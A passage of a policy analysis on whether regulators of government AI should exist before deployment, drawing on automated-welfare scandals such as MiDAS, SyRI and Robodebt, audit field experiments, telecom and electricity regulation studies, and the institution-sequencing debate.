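Claimants, their lawyers and local journalists exposed the false accusations. In autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start checking the system's findings. Auditors told the agency in April 2016 to explain its accusations better. That December, the public learned that a review of the fraud cases decided by computer had found an error rate of 93 per cent (Associated Press, 2017).

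The agency then reviewed about 28,000 more cases from 2013 to 2015, in which staff had played some part. It reversed 47.5 per cent of those it examined in early 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Human involvement may have roughly halved the error rate, although the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. It was still a poor safeguard, since almost half of the examined accusations were wrong, which fits Green's doubts about human oversight.

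In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, but it kept the software, MiDAS. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) was still explaining to auditors that December which kinds of pandemic fraud MiDAS could and could not handle. A later audit, covered by Michigan Capitol Confidential, found that the agency had programmed MiDAS incorrectly and might have missed $840 million in penalties. By then the agency was planning to replace it, at least eight years after promising to have staff check its results.

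### SyRI and the Hague court

In the Netherlands, a court stopped another fraud-detection system before the benefits affair brought down the cabinet. System Risk Indication, or SyRI, let tax, benefits and immigration authorities and city governments combine up to 17 categories of data, including people's housing, debts and education. A foundation replaced names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. It then restored the names of anyone the model flagged, and government analysts decided whom to report for investigation. People learned they were in the register of reports only if they asked.

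The DPA was the official supervisor. Under an earlier name, it had criticised a project that compared benefit claimants' water use with what they said about their living arrangements. Officials responded by building a separate environment, which they called the "black box", for such comparisons. SyRI's legal basis took effect in 2014.

In March 2018 a group of human rights lawyers, privacy campaigners, psychotherapists and others sued the Dutch state over SyRI, and a trade union joined them. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court accepted that the state should use new technology against fraud. But it found SyRI too hard to understand and verify to justify its intrusion into private life, and declared that the legislation had no binding effect. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, said in a statement carried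 by Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020) that this was one of the first times a court anywhere had stopped a welfare system of this kind.

### How long the faults took to establish

The table counts from the date each system, or the practice at issue, began to do harm. For SyRI, it counts from the date the legislation took effect.

| System | Start | First official finding used here | Detection lag | End of the practice |
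|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits, nationality data | January 2014 | July 2020, DPA | 6 years 6 months | 2019, when the affair ended |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | March 2017, tribunal | 1 year 8 months | November 2019 |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | December 2016, state review | 3 years 2 months | Autumn 2015, when the agency promised staff checks |
| SyRI | January 2014 | February 2020, court | 6 years 1 month | February 2020 |

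These figures depend on which dates and reviews are counted. Some Dutch families lost their allowances as early as 2004, and the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority three years before the DPA did. Michigan's review came from the state itself, not an independent overseer. Still, no overseer found a fault within a year, the time the earlier worked example assumed a functioning regulator would take.

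A short lag also did little to help most Robodebt victims. The scheme continued for two years and eight months after Carney's ruling, longer than it had run before the ruling. In Michigan and the Netherlands, public pressure ended or reduced the harm before the official finding listed in the table.

These cases became famous for failing, so they are weak evidence of how often automation fails. A list of scandals also understates how often oversight succeeds, because it omits systems that a regulator got fixed before launch. Harms such as long waits for disability support or thousands of separate mistakes by caseworkers are often missing too, since governments seldom hold royal commissions into them.

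The missing comparison matters most in Michigan, where the 2011 audit measured mistakes that cost the state money. Without a count of the people whom staff wrongly accused before 2013, nobody can say how much worse MiDAS was. The evidence from Australia is better because Human Services calculated the same debts by averaging and by having a caseworker use the pay records. The two results usually differed, though the difference sometimes favoured the claimant.

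### Whether a functioning regulator would have prevented the harm

All of these systems had some kind of overseer. As with Helios, a rule requiring only that an overseer exist would therefore not have stopped any of them.

Michigan offers the strongest case for a regulator. The Auditor General could criticise the agency but had no power to suspend MiDAS, and much of the auditor's work concerned lost public money. A regulator with a duty to protect claimants could have found the fault by checking a random sample of ten of the computer's fraud findings. If 93 per cent of all the findings were wrong, the chance that five or fewer of the ten would be wrong is about 3 in 10,000. Anyone who could read a claimant's file could have done the check. The regulator would have needed a shadow trial to do it before launch.

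The Australian Ombudsman could never order a halt and at first lacked information, but it had powers it didn't use. *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the royal commission's finding that Glenn took none of the steps available to get the legal question settled. The Office of Legal Services Coordination, which oversees government legal work, asked Human Services whether there was a problem. It could not compel an answer and dropped the matter after an unrecorded conversation. It never asked Social Services, which held the 2014 advice.

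A stronger regulator might also have been deceived, since some of the same officials had already misled the cabinet. Testing the method would have worked better than asking the department about it, because officials can withhold a legal opinion more easily than they can fake hundreds of payslips. With a few hundred closed cases and the pay records for each, an outsider could have repeated the 2014 comparison and found the same mismatch without reading any legal advice.

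The Ombudsman's investigation may have prolonged the scheme. The royal commission concluded that it "did more harm than good" because it helped the government deflect criticism. Ministers and officials cited the 2017 report as evidence that Robodebt was sound. This is a serious problem for any rule that requires oversight before deployment, because a weak regulator's approval could protect a bad system more than having no regulator would. It also strengthens the case for first testing whether the regulator can find a hidden fault.

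The Dutch DPA had a clear mandate over the nationality data and, from 2018, its GDPR powers. The reason it took so long to act is harder to establish. It may not have known how the tax authority used the data, or may have had other priorities. An inspection in 2014 could have ended the use of second nationality and perhaps exposed the blacklist years earlier. It would not have stopped staff from reclaiming whole allowances over small errors, because that practice came from benefits law. A functioning DPA would therefore have prevented the discrimination but only part of the financial harm.

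The fault in SyRI lay in the legislation. The DPA's job was to check that officials followed the rules, while the court could decide that the rules themselves violated human rights. More inspectors would not have given the DPA that role. But the court could act only because several organisations sued, and it took almost two years to reach a decision.

### What the two national governments changed

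After the benefits affair, the Dutch government set up a unit in the DPA to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. It opened in January 2023 with €1 million for its first year, less than 3 per cent of the DPA's budget, with plans to raise this to €3.6 million by 2026. The unit looks for risks that cut across sectors and helps regulators work together. It did not gain new powers to shut down an algorithm, so enforcement against a ministry that ignores it is still left to the DPA or another regulator with its own powers.

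In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions. The body would examine their technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use. The recommendation did not list lawfulness, which was Robodebt's central problem, or mention a power to suspend a system. A technical audit should still have caught the scheme's income averaging. The commission also wanted agencies to make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, who could also have spotted the averaging.

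The government accepted the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. It promised only to consider creating the new body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In April 2026, an opinion article in The New Daily complained that nothing had changed. Reforms to the existing overseer, the Ombudsman, have gone further. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that the government has implemented the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The royal commission had proposed, among other things, a legal duty on officials to help with the Ombudsman's investigations.

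The New Daily's article also described newer systems that assess people for government support. If a tribunal disagrees with one of their decisions, it can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again. Carney had more power in 2017, when he could forbid the department to use averaging in the case before him.

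## Field experiments on auditing public bodies and firms

An inquiry can establish who ignored a warning, but not what officials would have done under a better overseer. Researchers can test that by randomly assigning some organisations to closer oversight and comparing them with the rest. Nobody has done this with regulators of government AI. The nearest experiments concern stolen road money, corrupt local governments and factory pollution. They are still useful because the case for requiring oversight capacity before deployment depends on the assumption that people behave differently when somebody may check their work.

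### Village roads in Java

An Indonesian programme financed by a World Bank loan gives villages money for small projects, typically about $8,800. Many villages use it to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, and some of the money disappears. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were about to start building. Government auditors normally visited about 4 per cent of such projects. In randomly chosen subdistricts, containing 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come.

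Olken measured theft separately from the audits. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The team also built four short roads to learn how much material is lost when nobody steals any. In ordinary villages, about 27.7 per cent of the spending on roads was unaccounted for. In villages expecting an audit, it was 19.2 per cent, nearly a third lower. The estimate is imprecise, and one way of analysing the data reduces the difference from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8. When smaller works such as culverts were included, the difference was about 9 points in every version of the analysis.

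Auditors visited some villages during construction as well as afterwards, but these villages did no better than those that only expected a visit at the end. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made. Each audit cost about $335 and prevented about $468 of theft, and Olken thought a 25 or 50 per cent chance of an audit might achieve most of the benefit for less.

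The threat of an audit reduced theft even though prosecution was unlikely. Auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of the villages, but mostly procedural faults such as missing receipts, which prove little in court. They read their findings aloud at a village meeting, and theft fell furthest where the village head faced an election within two years. This gives some support to the idea behind the ICO's reprimands, that publicity can discipline a public body without a fine. The comparison is limited, however, because the audits were certain to happen and the people at the meeting would be using the road.

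Some officials may have partly replaced theft with nepotism. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Olken leaned towards this explanation, since the auditors did not check who got the jobs, though the relatives may have been hired because they were reliable workers. An agency whose regulator counts only wrongful refusals might similarly let its AI agent leave difficult claims undecided.

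Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. Sending out hundreds of invitations increased attendance by about 40 per cent at the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This greatly reduced the wage money that went missing, but there was no similar fall in losses on materials, which made up most of the budget. The difference is probably because a worker gains personally from recovering unpaid wages, while the whole village shares the benefit of a thicker road, so each person can leave the checking to somebody else. Complaints about a benefits agent have the same limitation, because a claimant gains only from overturning their own refusal.

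### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) used the lottery to estimate that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made subsequent legal action 20 per cent more likely. The sample covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*.

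The effect is small compared with the one in Java, but the two experiments measured different things. Javanese officials knew that an auditor was coming, while mayors in the Brazilian lottery knew only that one might. The 8 per cent is therefore the additional effect of having already been audited, and excludes any deterrent effect the lottery had on mayors whose towns were never picked. This result supports Kit Malthouse's argument to the Information Commissioner that an organisation that has been investigated will try to avoid another investigation.

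The two studies differ on what officials feared. In Java, the approach of an election strengthened the audits' effect. Avis and colleagues used a model of politicians' behaviour to separate the possible causes, and attributed most of the reduction in corruption to consequences other than losing votes. That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, but it is more relevant to government AI because the officials who choose a benefits agent don't stand for election. They would need to fear something else, such as a court order or damage to their careers.

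### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an honest auditor risks losing the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement in 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers checked a fifth of the readings by repeating them, and in the second year the most accurate auditors earned more.

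Under the usual rules, factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings. A check of the ordinary system found that 29 per cent of audits falsely put a reading within the legal limit, often just below it. The new arrangement cut such false reports by 80 per cent. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported more pollution when the factory wasn't paying them, so better recruits can't explain the improvement.

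Factories responded by cutting emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The size of this effect depends partly on a few extreme factories, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11. The dirtiest factories made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10 per cent of the time when a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, but more than 70 per cent of the time when a factory exceeded ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed conduct mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

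The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. They doubted that higher pay would have worked on its own, and cited a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

Government AI could easily reproduce Gujarat's original problem. If a ministry or its vendor hires the firm that audits an AI benefits agent, the firm's next contract depends on pleasing the client. A small regulator could avoid this by collecting the fees, assigning the auditors and having somebody repeat a sample of their tests. It would need fewer staff than if it did every audit itself, but it would still need people who can tell a good test from a bad one.

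### Why twice as many inspections achieved so little

The same researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, with the regulator's own inspectors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen factories and also picked the targets of the extra visits at random. Each group had 480 factories. Compliance rose only slightly.

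Leniency towards these factories is an unlikely explanation. Duflo and colleagues explained in a supplement to the article that the officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from factories in the treatment group. Letters reminding factories of their legal limits had no significant effect either.

The researchers attributed the small effect of the additional visits to poor targeting. When inspectors chose where to go, they visited half of the factories less than once a year and the ones they suspected most up to ten times. The additional visits were random and found fewer extreme polluters. In the researchers' simulations, visits that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the additional visits achieved little. The regulator's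 information was also poor, and better monitoring would have helped it choose which factories to visit.

A simple model of deterrence helps to connect these results. Olken traced the underlying idea, that monitoring and punishment together can control corruption, to a 1974 article by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler. Let *a* be the chance of an inspection, *d* the chance that an inspector finds usable evidence of a violation, and *s* the cost of the penalty. Somebody who would gain *g* by breaking the rules has a reason to obey if

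*a* · *d* · *s* > *g*

Suppose an inspection is certain, but inspectors find usable evidence only one time in ten and the penalty is five times the gain from cheating. The expected penalty is then half the gain, so cheating is still profitable. This may be why almost a fifth of the money was still missing in Javanese villages that were sure of an audit.

Hiring inspectors mainly raises *a*. In Gujarat, the extra inspections raised *a* at many factories where *s* was close to zero, because small violations seldom led to a serious penalty. Changing who paid the auditors raised *d* without adding inspectors. Measured by inspections, the regulator's capacity at the selected factories doubled, but pollution hardly changed. A precondition that counts posts or inspections could overstate capacity in the same way. A better test would also cover how inspectors choose their targets, who pays the people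 they rely on for evidence, and what happened after the last serious finding.

Freedom to choose targets helps a regulator only if it has some idea where the problems are and time to pursue them. Data protection authorities often lack that time because they are busy with complaints. A new AI regulator would also have no inspection history, so at first its choices might be little better than random. A public register of systems and access to appeal records would help it choose. Random checks are still useful within a single system, since an AI agent that misreads a form will probably misread it in many of the files an inspector pulls. The regulator therefore needs discretion mainly to choose which agencies to inspect.

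### How well the results apply to government AI

All four studies needed a way to detect wrongdoing that did not rely on the word of the people under inspection. Engineers can measure the gravel in a road or the chemicals in waste water. A wrong decision on a disability claim may be visible only to the claimant, and two experienced caseworkers may disagree about whether it was wrong. The closest equivalent to a physical measurement is to have independent caseworkers decide a random sample of claims again. Australia's Department of Human Services made a similar check in 2014 and found the fault in income averaging, but it is easier to recalculate a debt from payslips than to reassess a disability claim based on back pain.

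Deterrence also depends on whether officials know about the fault. A village official who pads an invoice knows about the theft and can stop when an auditor is due. A ministry may not know that its AI agent misreads a form, so the threat of an inspection cannot directly deter the error and can only give the ministry a reason to look for it. Deterrence might have worked better on Robodebt, since lawyers had warned officials about income averaging. When nobody in the agency knows about a fault, the regulator's ability to find it matters more than the threat of an inspection.

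Agencies could also prepare for inspections. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its cleaning equipment on the day. A benefits agency could assign extra staff to check the agent's decisions during the week of an inspection. A regulator with access to the logs could avoid this problem by examining decisions from months earlier.

Most of this evidence also comes from short trials. Olken warned that villages might learn to bribe auditors who kept coming back. Duflo and colleagues warned that the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. The Brazilian result is more reassuring because it shows an effect on conduct after an audit ended.

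None of the experiments compared oversight that began before an activity with the same oversight introduced later. Gujarat's factories and Brazil's municipalities were already operating when the experiments began. The experiment in Javanese villages comes closest to making this comparison, because officials heard about the audit before they spent any money. Visits after construction seemed to work as well as earlier ones, which suggests that officials need to expect an inspection when they make their decisions, but that the inspection itself can come later.

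For government AI, that would mean having a credible regulator at launch, without necessarily requiring it to approve the system first. A regulator needs some capacity to be credible. Indonesia's audit agency already existed, and it visited one village in each selected subdistrict early on to show that the threat of audits was real. A regulator with only a director and two lawyers would struggle to do the same. But the control villages in Java never got a stronger audit regime later, so the experiment cannot show how much a government loses by setting up its regulator a year after it deploys the system.

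## Cross-country studies of setting up the regulator first

National governments have come closer than any field experiment to testing whether it matters if the regulator comes first. From the 1980s onwards, many developing countries sold their state telephone and electricity companies to private owners. Some set up a regulator before the sale, some did so afterwards, and others never did. Because the dates are on record and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, collects figures on telephone lines from most countries, researchers can check whether people got more phones where the regulator came first.

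In the early 1990s, economists were already arguing about whether to set up regulators before selling state companies. Many Western advisers urged Eastern European governments to sell quickly, assuming that market institutions would develop once companies had private owners. Some also wanted to shrink the state before communists could return to power. Their opponents replied that a private monopoly can still restrict its service unless somebody stops it.

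### Wallsten's two studies of telephones

*An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation* (Wallsten, 1999) uses data from 30 African and Latin American countries between 1984 and 1997. It compares each country with itself over time, adjusting for trends common to all countries and for changes in income, population and several other factors. The study counts any regulator separate from the ministry.

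| Measure | Average | Change with privatisation alone | Change with privatisation and a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main telephone lines per 100 people | 4.45 | −1.45 | −0.21 |
| Connection capacity per 100 people | 5.30 | −1.48 | +0.09 |
| Payphones per million people | 816 | −220 | +648 |

Privatisation without a regulator was associated with a loss of telephone lines equal to about a third of the average number, and having a regulator nearly cancelled that loss. Wallsten also reported that capacity, the number of lines the network could connect, rose when a country had both privatisation and a regulator. But the rise was less than 2 per cent of the average, and it disappears if one includes the study's small negative estimate for having a regulator. The increase in payphones was much larger and remains after the same adjustment.

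These results are about having both a sale and a regulator, not about which came first. A country counted as having both even if its regulator opened five years after the sale.

Wallsten (2002), in *Does sequencing matter?*, used data on 197 countries from 1985 to 1999 to compare countries that created a regulator before privatising their telephone companies with countries that did not. Those that created the regulator first had more investment in telecommunications, fixed lines and mobile phones. Investors also paid more for their telephone companies. The version published a year later, *Of Carts and Horses*, reached the same conclusions.

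Wallsten argues that sale prices were higher where the regulator came first because investors want compensation for risk when the rules are unclear. A telephone company can't dig up its cables and take them elsewhere, so a government that promised high call charges before the sale may be tempted to cut them once the cables are in the ground. Suppose a company would be worth $1 billion if the government kept its promise and $400 million if it didn't. A buyer who sees an even chance of each would pay at most $700 million. If an independent regulator reduced the chance of a broken promise to one in ten, the buyer could pay up to $940 million. The risk of a broken promise also discourages the new owner from laying more cables, so reducing that risk would explain why investment and phone access rose along with sale prices.

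Pargal's *Regulation and Private Sector Investment in Infrastructure* also linked independent regulators to a lower perceived risk of expropriation. It covered water, power, telecommunications, railways and roads in nine Latin American countries between 1980 and 1998.

### Electricity in 25 countries

If the explanation is right, the order should matter in other industries with expensive, immovable equipment. *Competition, Regulation and Privatisation of Electricity Generation in Developing Countries* (Zhang, Parker and Kirkpatrick, 2004) used data from 1985 to 2001 to examine 25 countries that had sold some of their generating capacity. Where the regulator came first, privatisation was associated with about 6 per cent more electricity per person and 4 to 5 per cent more generating capacity. Neither a regulator nor privatisation made a measurable difference on its own. The results for output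 per worker were inconclusive, partly because some staff figures included water company workers.

The finding depends on few countries. Only eight clearly had a regulator before the year of the first sale, according to the dates Zhang and colleagues list. Seven were in Latin America and the other was South Africa. Nicaragua and South Africa sold their first generators in 2001, the last year of the data, so they add almost no evidence. If Latin American electricity grew faster in the 1990s for some other reason, the finding could reflect that reason rather than the effect of the regulators.

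Half of the eight had also let generators compete before the sale. Zhang and colleagues found gains of similar size where competition came first, but they tested the two orders separately, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from the regulator rather than competition.

### Conflicting results

Cambini, Ezzat and Staropoli (2017), in *Do reforms sequences matter for telecom sector performance?*, studied 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa from 1995 to 2010. They estimated that creating a regulator before privatisation increased the number of fixed lines and shortened waiting lists. But it was also associated with higher fixed-line prices and more faults, and companies repaired a smaller share of faults by the next working day.

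The higher prices may reflect the end of subsidies that governments had often provided for home phones. Cambini and colleagues also suspected capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the company it supervises. They thought this more likely where the regulator lacks money or expertise and has to rely on the company for information.

Cambini and colleagues' estimate for fixed lines is less secure than Wallsten's. In the raw averages, countries had 11.3 lines per 100 people after a sale with a regulator already in place, and 13.1 in all other cases. The advantage of having a regulator first appeared only after a statistical adjustment, which used each country's level of democracy, legal tradition, income from natural resources and year of independence to predict its reforms, and then compared the predicted reforms with the number of lines. This works only if those four factors affect the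 number of lines solely through the reforms. A government with oil money could pay for more lines without reform, although the study allowed for income per person. Only Bahrain, Qatar, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates had privatised before creating a regulator, and all but Sudan are rich Gulf states.

Cambini and colleagues also looked at countries that created a regulator before letting other companies compete. These countries had fewer fixed lines, higher fixed prices and lower productivity, with no change in mobile access or prices. The researchers blamed the established company's capture of the regulator. The 2017 results are hard to reconcile with *Do reform sequences affect the telecommunications sector?*, a summary of the version published in 2018, which described creating a regulator before both privatisation and competition as essential, especially for mobile phones.

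Estimates can also vary widely within one study. In *Institutions and Infrastructure Investment in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, Maiorano and Stern (2007) analysed data on 30 countries from 1990 to 2004 in several ways to examine whether the countries had more mobile subscribers once they had a separate regulator. They did not test the order of reforms.

| Method | Estimated effect of a regulator on mobile subscribers |
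|---|---|
| Compare each country with itself over time | 57 per cent more |
| Also allow for subscriber numbers in the previous two years | About 11 per cent more in the long run |
| Correct a bias that the previous method introduces | No significant effect |
| Estimate phones, income and regulation together | Three times as many |

Maiorano and Stern called the last estimate unrealistically high. They treated the 11 per cent as significant, but the standard error printed beside the underlying estimate is more than twice that estimate. The table gives some support for their conclusion that regulators have a positive effect, but almost none for any particular size of effect.

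### Whether better-governed countries set up regulators first

All these studies face the problem that governments chose for themselves whether to set up the regulator before the sale. For example, suppose two countries have poor telephone service. One has a capable finance ministry, which spends two years setting up a regulator and then sells the telephone company to a carefully chosen buyer. The other is nearly bankrupt and sells to whoever can pay by the end of the month. If the first country has more phones ten years later, the regulator may have helped, but so may the better choice of buyer, sounder public finances or courts that enforce contracts.

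According to Cambini and colleagues, Wallsten acknowledged that governments may rush to sell their worst companies, while governments with better companies can take their time and create a regulator first. Companies sold after a regulator was set up might therefore have done better even without one.

Comparing each country with itself over time controls for lasting differences between countries, such as a long tradition of competent administration, but not for other changes during the same period. If a new reforming government creates a regulator and also reforms the courts, the estimated effect of the regulator may include the effect of the court reforms. Wallsten's first study conceded much of this, describing the regulator variable as a sign of a country's "propensity to undertake regulatory reforms" rather than a measure of what the regulator did.

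Gasmi and Recuero Virto (2008), in *The determinants and impact of telecommunications reforms in developing countries*, tried to separate cause from effect with data on 86 countries from 1985 to 1999. They first found that creating a regulator helped to predict later changes in the number of fixed lines, but also that changes in the number of lines helped to predict the creation of a regulator, so a simple comparison could mislead.

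They then studied what led governments to create regulators. A government was more likely to create one when its institutions were improving, as measured by an index covering corruption, the bureaucracy, law and order, and the safety of investments and contracts. This selection problem would make regulators look more effective than they are. Governments were also more likely to create a regulator after slow growth in telephone lines. That could make regulators look less effective if the company went on struggling, or more effective if it would have recovered anyway.

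Gasmi and Recuero Virto estimated the regulator's effect in two ways. In the simpler version, a new regulator was associated with about 2.3 per cent more telephone lines two years later, a barely significant result. The second version used earlier values of the data to predict when a regulator would appear, so that current changes in the telephone network could not distort the comparison. The estimate rose to about 4.2 per cent but was too imprecise to be significant. It was therefore unclear from the data, which covered 86 countries over 15 years, whether regulators help. Gasmi and Recuero Virto also tested only whether a regulator existed, and nobody has applied the same correction to Wallsten's finding about the order of reforms.

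Gasmi and Recuero Virto disagreed with Wallsten about privatisation, which in their data increased the number of telephone lines. They suggested that earlier studies had gone wrong by mixing rich and poor countries, but Wallsten's first study included no rich ones. The results may also differ because Wallsten counted any sale, however small, as privatisation, while Gasmi and Recuero Virto measured the share of the company that investors bought.

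### Regulators on paper

The studies also provide little evidence of how well the regulators worked. Zhang and colleagues counted any electricity regulator that a country claimed was outside a ministry's direct control, and they warned that such a regulator's independence could be quite limited in practice. Maiorano and Stern likewise relied on formal features, such as whether the law separated the regulator from the ministry. Both studies would have counted an office with a director and two lawyers, even if it existed only in form.

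This weakness could lead a study to understate the benefit of a functioning regulator. If half of the regulators in a sample did nothing and the other half increased the number of phone lines by 10 per cent, a study that counted them all would find an average increase of 5 per cent. But the study could overstate the benefit if governments that created regulators, even idle ones, tended to be improving in other ways.

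In 1999 Wallsten wrote that it would help to know each regulator's budget, number of employees, training, experience and enforcement powers, which are close to the components of oversight capacity. Maiorano and Stern had data on one related feature, whether the regulator's money came from outside the government's budget, and found that it made no significant difference to mobile phone use. This slightly weakens the case for protecting an AI regulator with independent funding, though a secure budget can still be too small.

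### From telephone companies to government AI

Telephone regulators had to stop a private monopoly from exploiting its customers and assure investors that the government would keep its word. The first task differs from that of a regulator of government AI, which must restrain the state that created it. The second has more in common with overseeing a benefits agency, because it also means restraining the state.

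Investors who distrusted the rules offered less for the telephone company or stayed away, so a finance minister could expect an early regulator to bring in money. People who claim disability support have no such financial leverage over a government. A ministry that deploys an AI agent without a regulator gets the same software at the same price, and its vendor has little reason to ask for stricter supervision.

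The studies are also limited because they measured how much service people received, not how many people the company treated wrongly. A company can add telephone lines and still send out thousands of false bills, so the results can't show that an early regulator would reduce wrongful refusals of benefits. They are more relevant to the critics' fear that waiting for a regulator holds back a useful service. In the electricity study, countries that had a regulator but had not yet privatised generated about as much power as would otherwise be expected. Four of the eight countries that clearly put the regulator first sold their first generators within two years of creating it.

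Countries that waited to privatise until they had a regulator lost little, partly because the state companies kept generating electricity, much as caseworkers would go on deciding claims. Privatisation without an earlier regulator also brought no measurable gain. Claimants would lose far more during a two-year wait for an AI agent that would have cut a six-month queue to a few days.

The telephone studies also suggest why governments create regulators. Maiorano and Stern could predict little about which countries would have one, except that countries that had sold most of their telephone company were much more likely to. They noted that governments often introduced a regulator because they wanted to privatise. This fits the argument that a minister who wants an AI system will fund the regulator if deployment has to wait for it. However, investors had a reason to check more than the statute,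 because they could lose their own money by trusting a weak regulator, while a minister who certifies an AI regulator doesn't take that risk.

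## The debate over the order in which states build institutions

Political scientists have long argued about the order in which countries acquire the institutions that restrain governments, such as courts, elections and an impartial civil service. None of the main works in this debate deals with AI, so applying them to a benefits agency that uses AI means reasoning by analogy.

In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that many developing countries suffered coups and riots because demands on the government grew faster than the parties, courts and ministries needed to deal with them. Those demands grew as people moved to cities and learned to read. Huntington concluded that a country needs effective authority before anyone can usefully limit it. A ministry that already pays claims on time has that authority, so his argument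 is not a reason to delay creating a regulator for it.

### Elections before institutions

After the US invaded Iraq in 2003, people debated whether democracy could take hold in a country without working courts or ministries. *How Democracy Was Born* (Berman, 2007) describes two camps. Preconditionists think democracy lasts only where certain institutions or social conditions already exist, while universalists think it can emerge almost anywhere.

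Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder were leading preconditionists. In *Prone to Violence* (2005), they reported that countries that had weak institutions and went through an incomplete transition to democracy were four times more likely than other states to become involved in wars. In *Exchange* (2007), their contribution to a *Journal of Democracy* debate on the subject, they advised outsiders to encourage a functioning bureaucracy and the basis of a legal system before mass elections, whenever possible.

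The fourfold difference doesn't show that the opposite order would have prevented war, since being close to war may itself have weakened a country's institutions and stalled its transition. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to follow several institutions through many stages of change, and Morrison, Sato and colleagues wrote that existing quantitative methods were not equipped for this. The statistical tests on telephone and electricity reforms were easier because they covered only two or three dated events in each country.

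Berman used historical evidence instead and found that very few of today's stable democracies had followed the orderly path that scholars attribute to England. France declared a republic with universal suffrage in the 1790s, executed tens of thousands of people and ended the decade under a military dictator. Yet when the monarchy returned in 1814, the king had to accept a constitution with a parliament and equality before the law. Germany built its institutions first, with a fairly efficient civil service and the rule of law by 1871, but this did not produce a calm transition. Its chancellor did not need parliament's approval to stay in office, and by 1914 its government was deadlocked and some conservatives welcomed risky military adventures as a way to prevent democracy.

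In another contribution to the *Exchange* (2007), Francis Fukuyama largely agreed with the critics of sequencing but thought they had overlooked an earlier step. He argued that a state first needs a coherent nation, and that creating one has usually meant changing borders or moving populations, seldom peacefully. A country whose ministries already function faces no close equivalent of that problem.

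### Why "first" can become "never"

The article under debate was *How Democracies Emerge* (2007), by Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. Carothers argued that people who advise building institutions first overestimate how willing and able autocrats are to build them.

The rule of law requires independent judges, equal treatment and officials who answer to the law. All of these threaten an autocrat's hold on power, as does a civil service with its own authority. The desire for economic growth gives the autocrat little reason to accept them, because an economy can grow without much progress towards the rule of law. An autocrat therefore has good reason to promise reform and then obstruct it. The unfinished reforms become a respectable excuse for postponing elections, and an autocrat who decides when the country is ready can postpone them indefinitely.

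Carothers (2009), in *Rule of Law Temptations*, noted that Chinese officials and Egypt's then president, Hosni Mubarak, had used this excuse. Generations of authoritarian rulers in Latin America had claimed to be strengthening the state and the law, but left both weak. A few autocrats did strengthen them, mainly in a small group of Asian countries. Carothers also doubted that governments could control the timing. When Indonesia's authoritarian government collapsed in the late 1990s, people demanded elections whether or not the country was ready.

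Carothers accepted that a state needs a monopoly of force and some minimal ability to function before it democratises, but argued that it should not wait until its institutions are capable, efficient and impartial. In difficult cases he preferred gradualism, which introduces real but limited competition early, for example through local elections or independent media. Mansfield and Snyder restated their warning about violence, and Carothers (2007) complained in *The Debate on "Sequencing"* that they had mischaracterised his argument and failed to address its main claim.

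The incentives are different for government AI. An autocrat who dislikes elections gains from delaying them, but a minister who wants an AI agent to administer benefits has a reason to build the regulator quickly if it must come first. Building both at once looks more like the arrangement Carothers distrusted, because a minister who already has the agent has little reason to fund its regulator. Carothers did not discuss such a case, but this reasoning gives some support for requiring the regulator first.

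Carothers's objection still applies to such a requirement if a minister who dislikes the project controls the regulator's budget or decides when the regulator is ready. A gradualist compromise would let the agency start using the agent in one district once the regulator has a few essential abilities, such as reading the agent's logs and ordering a halt. The regulator would acquire the rest as the agency expands that use.

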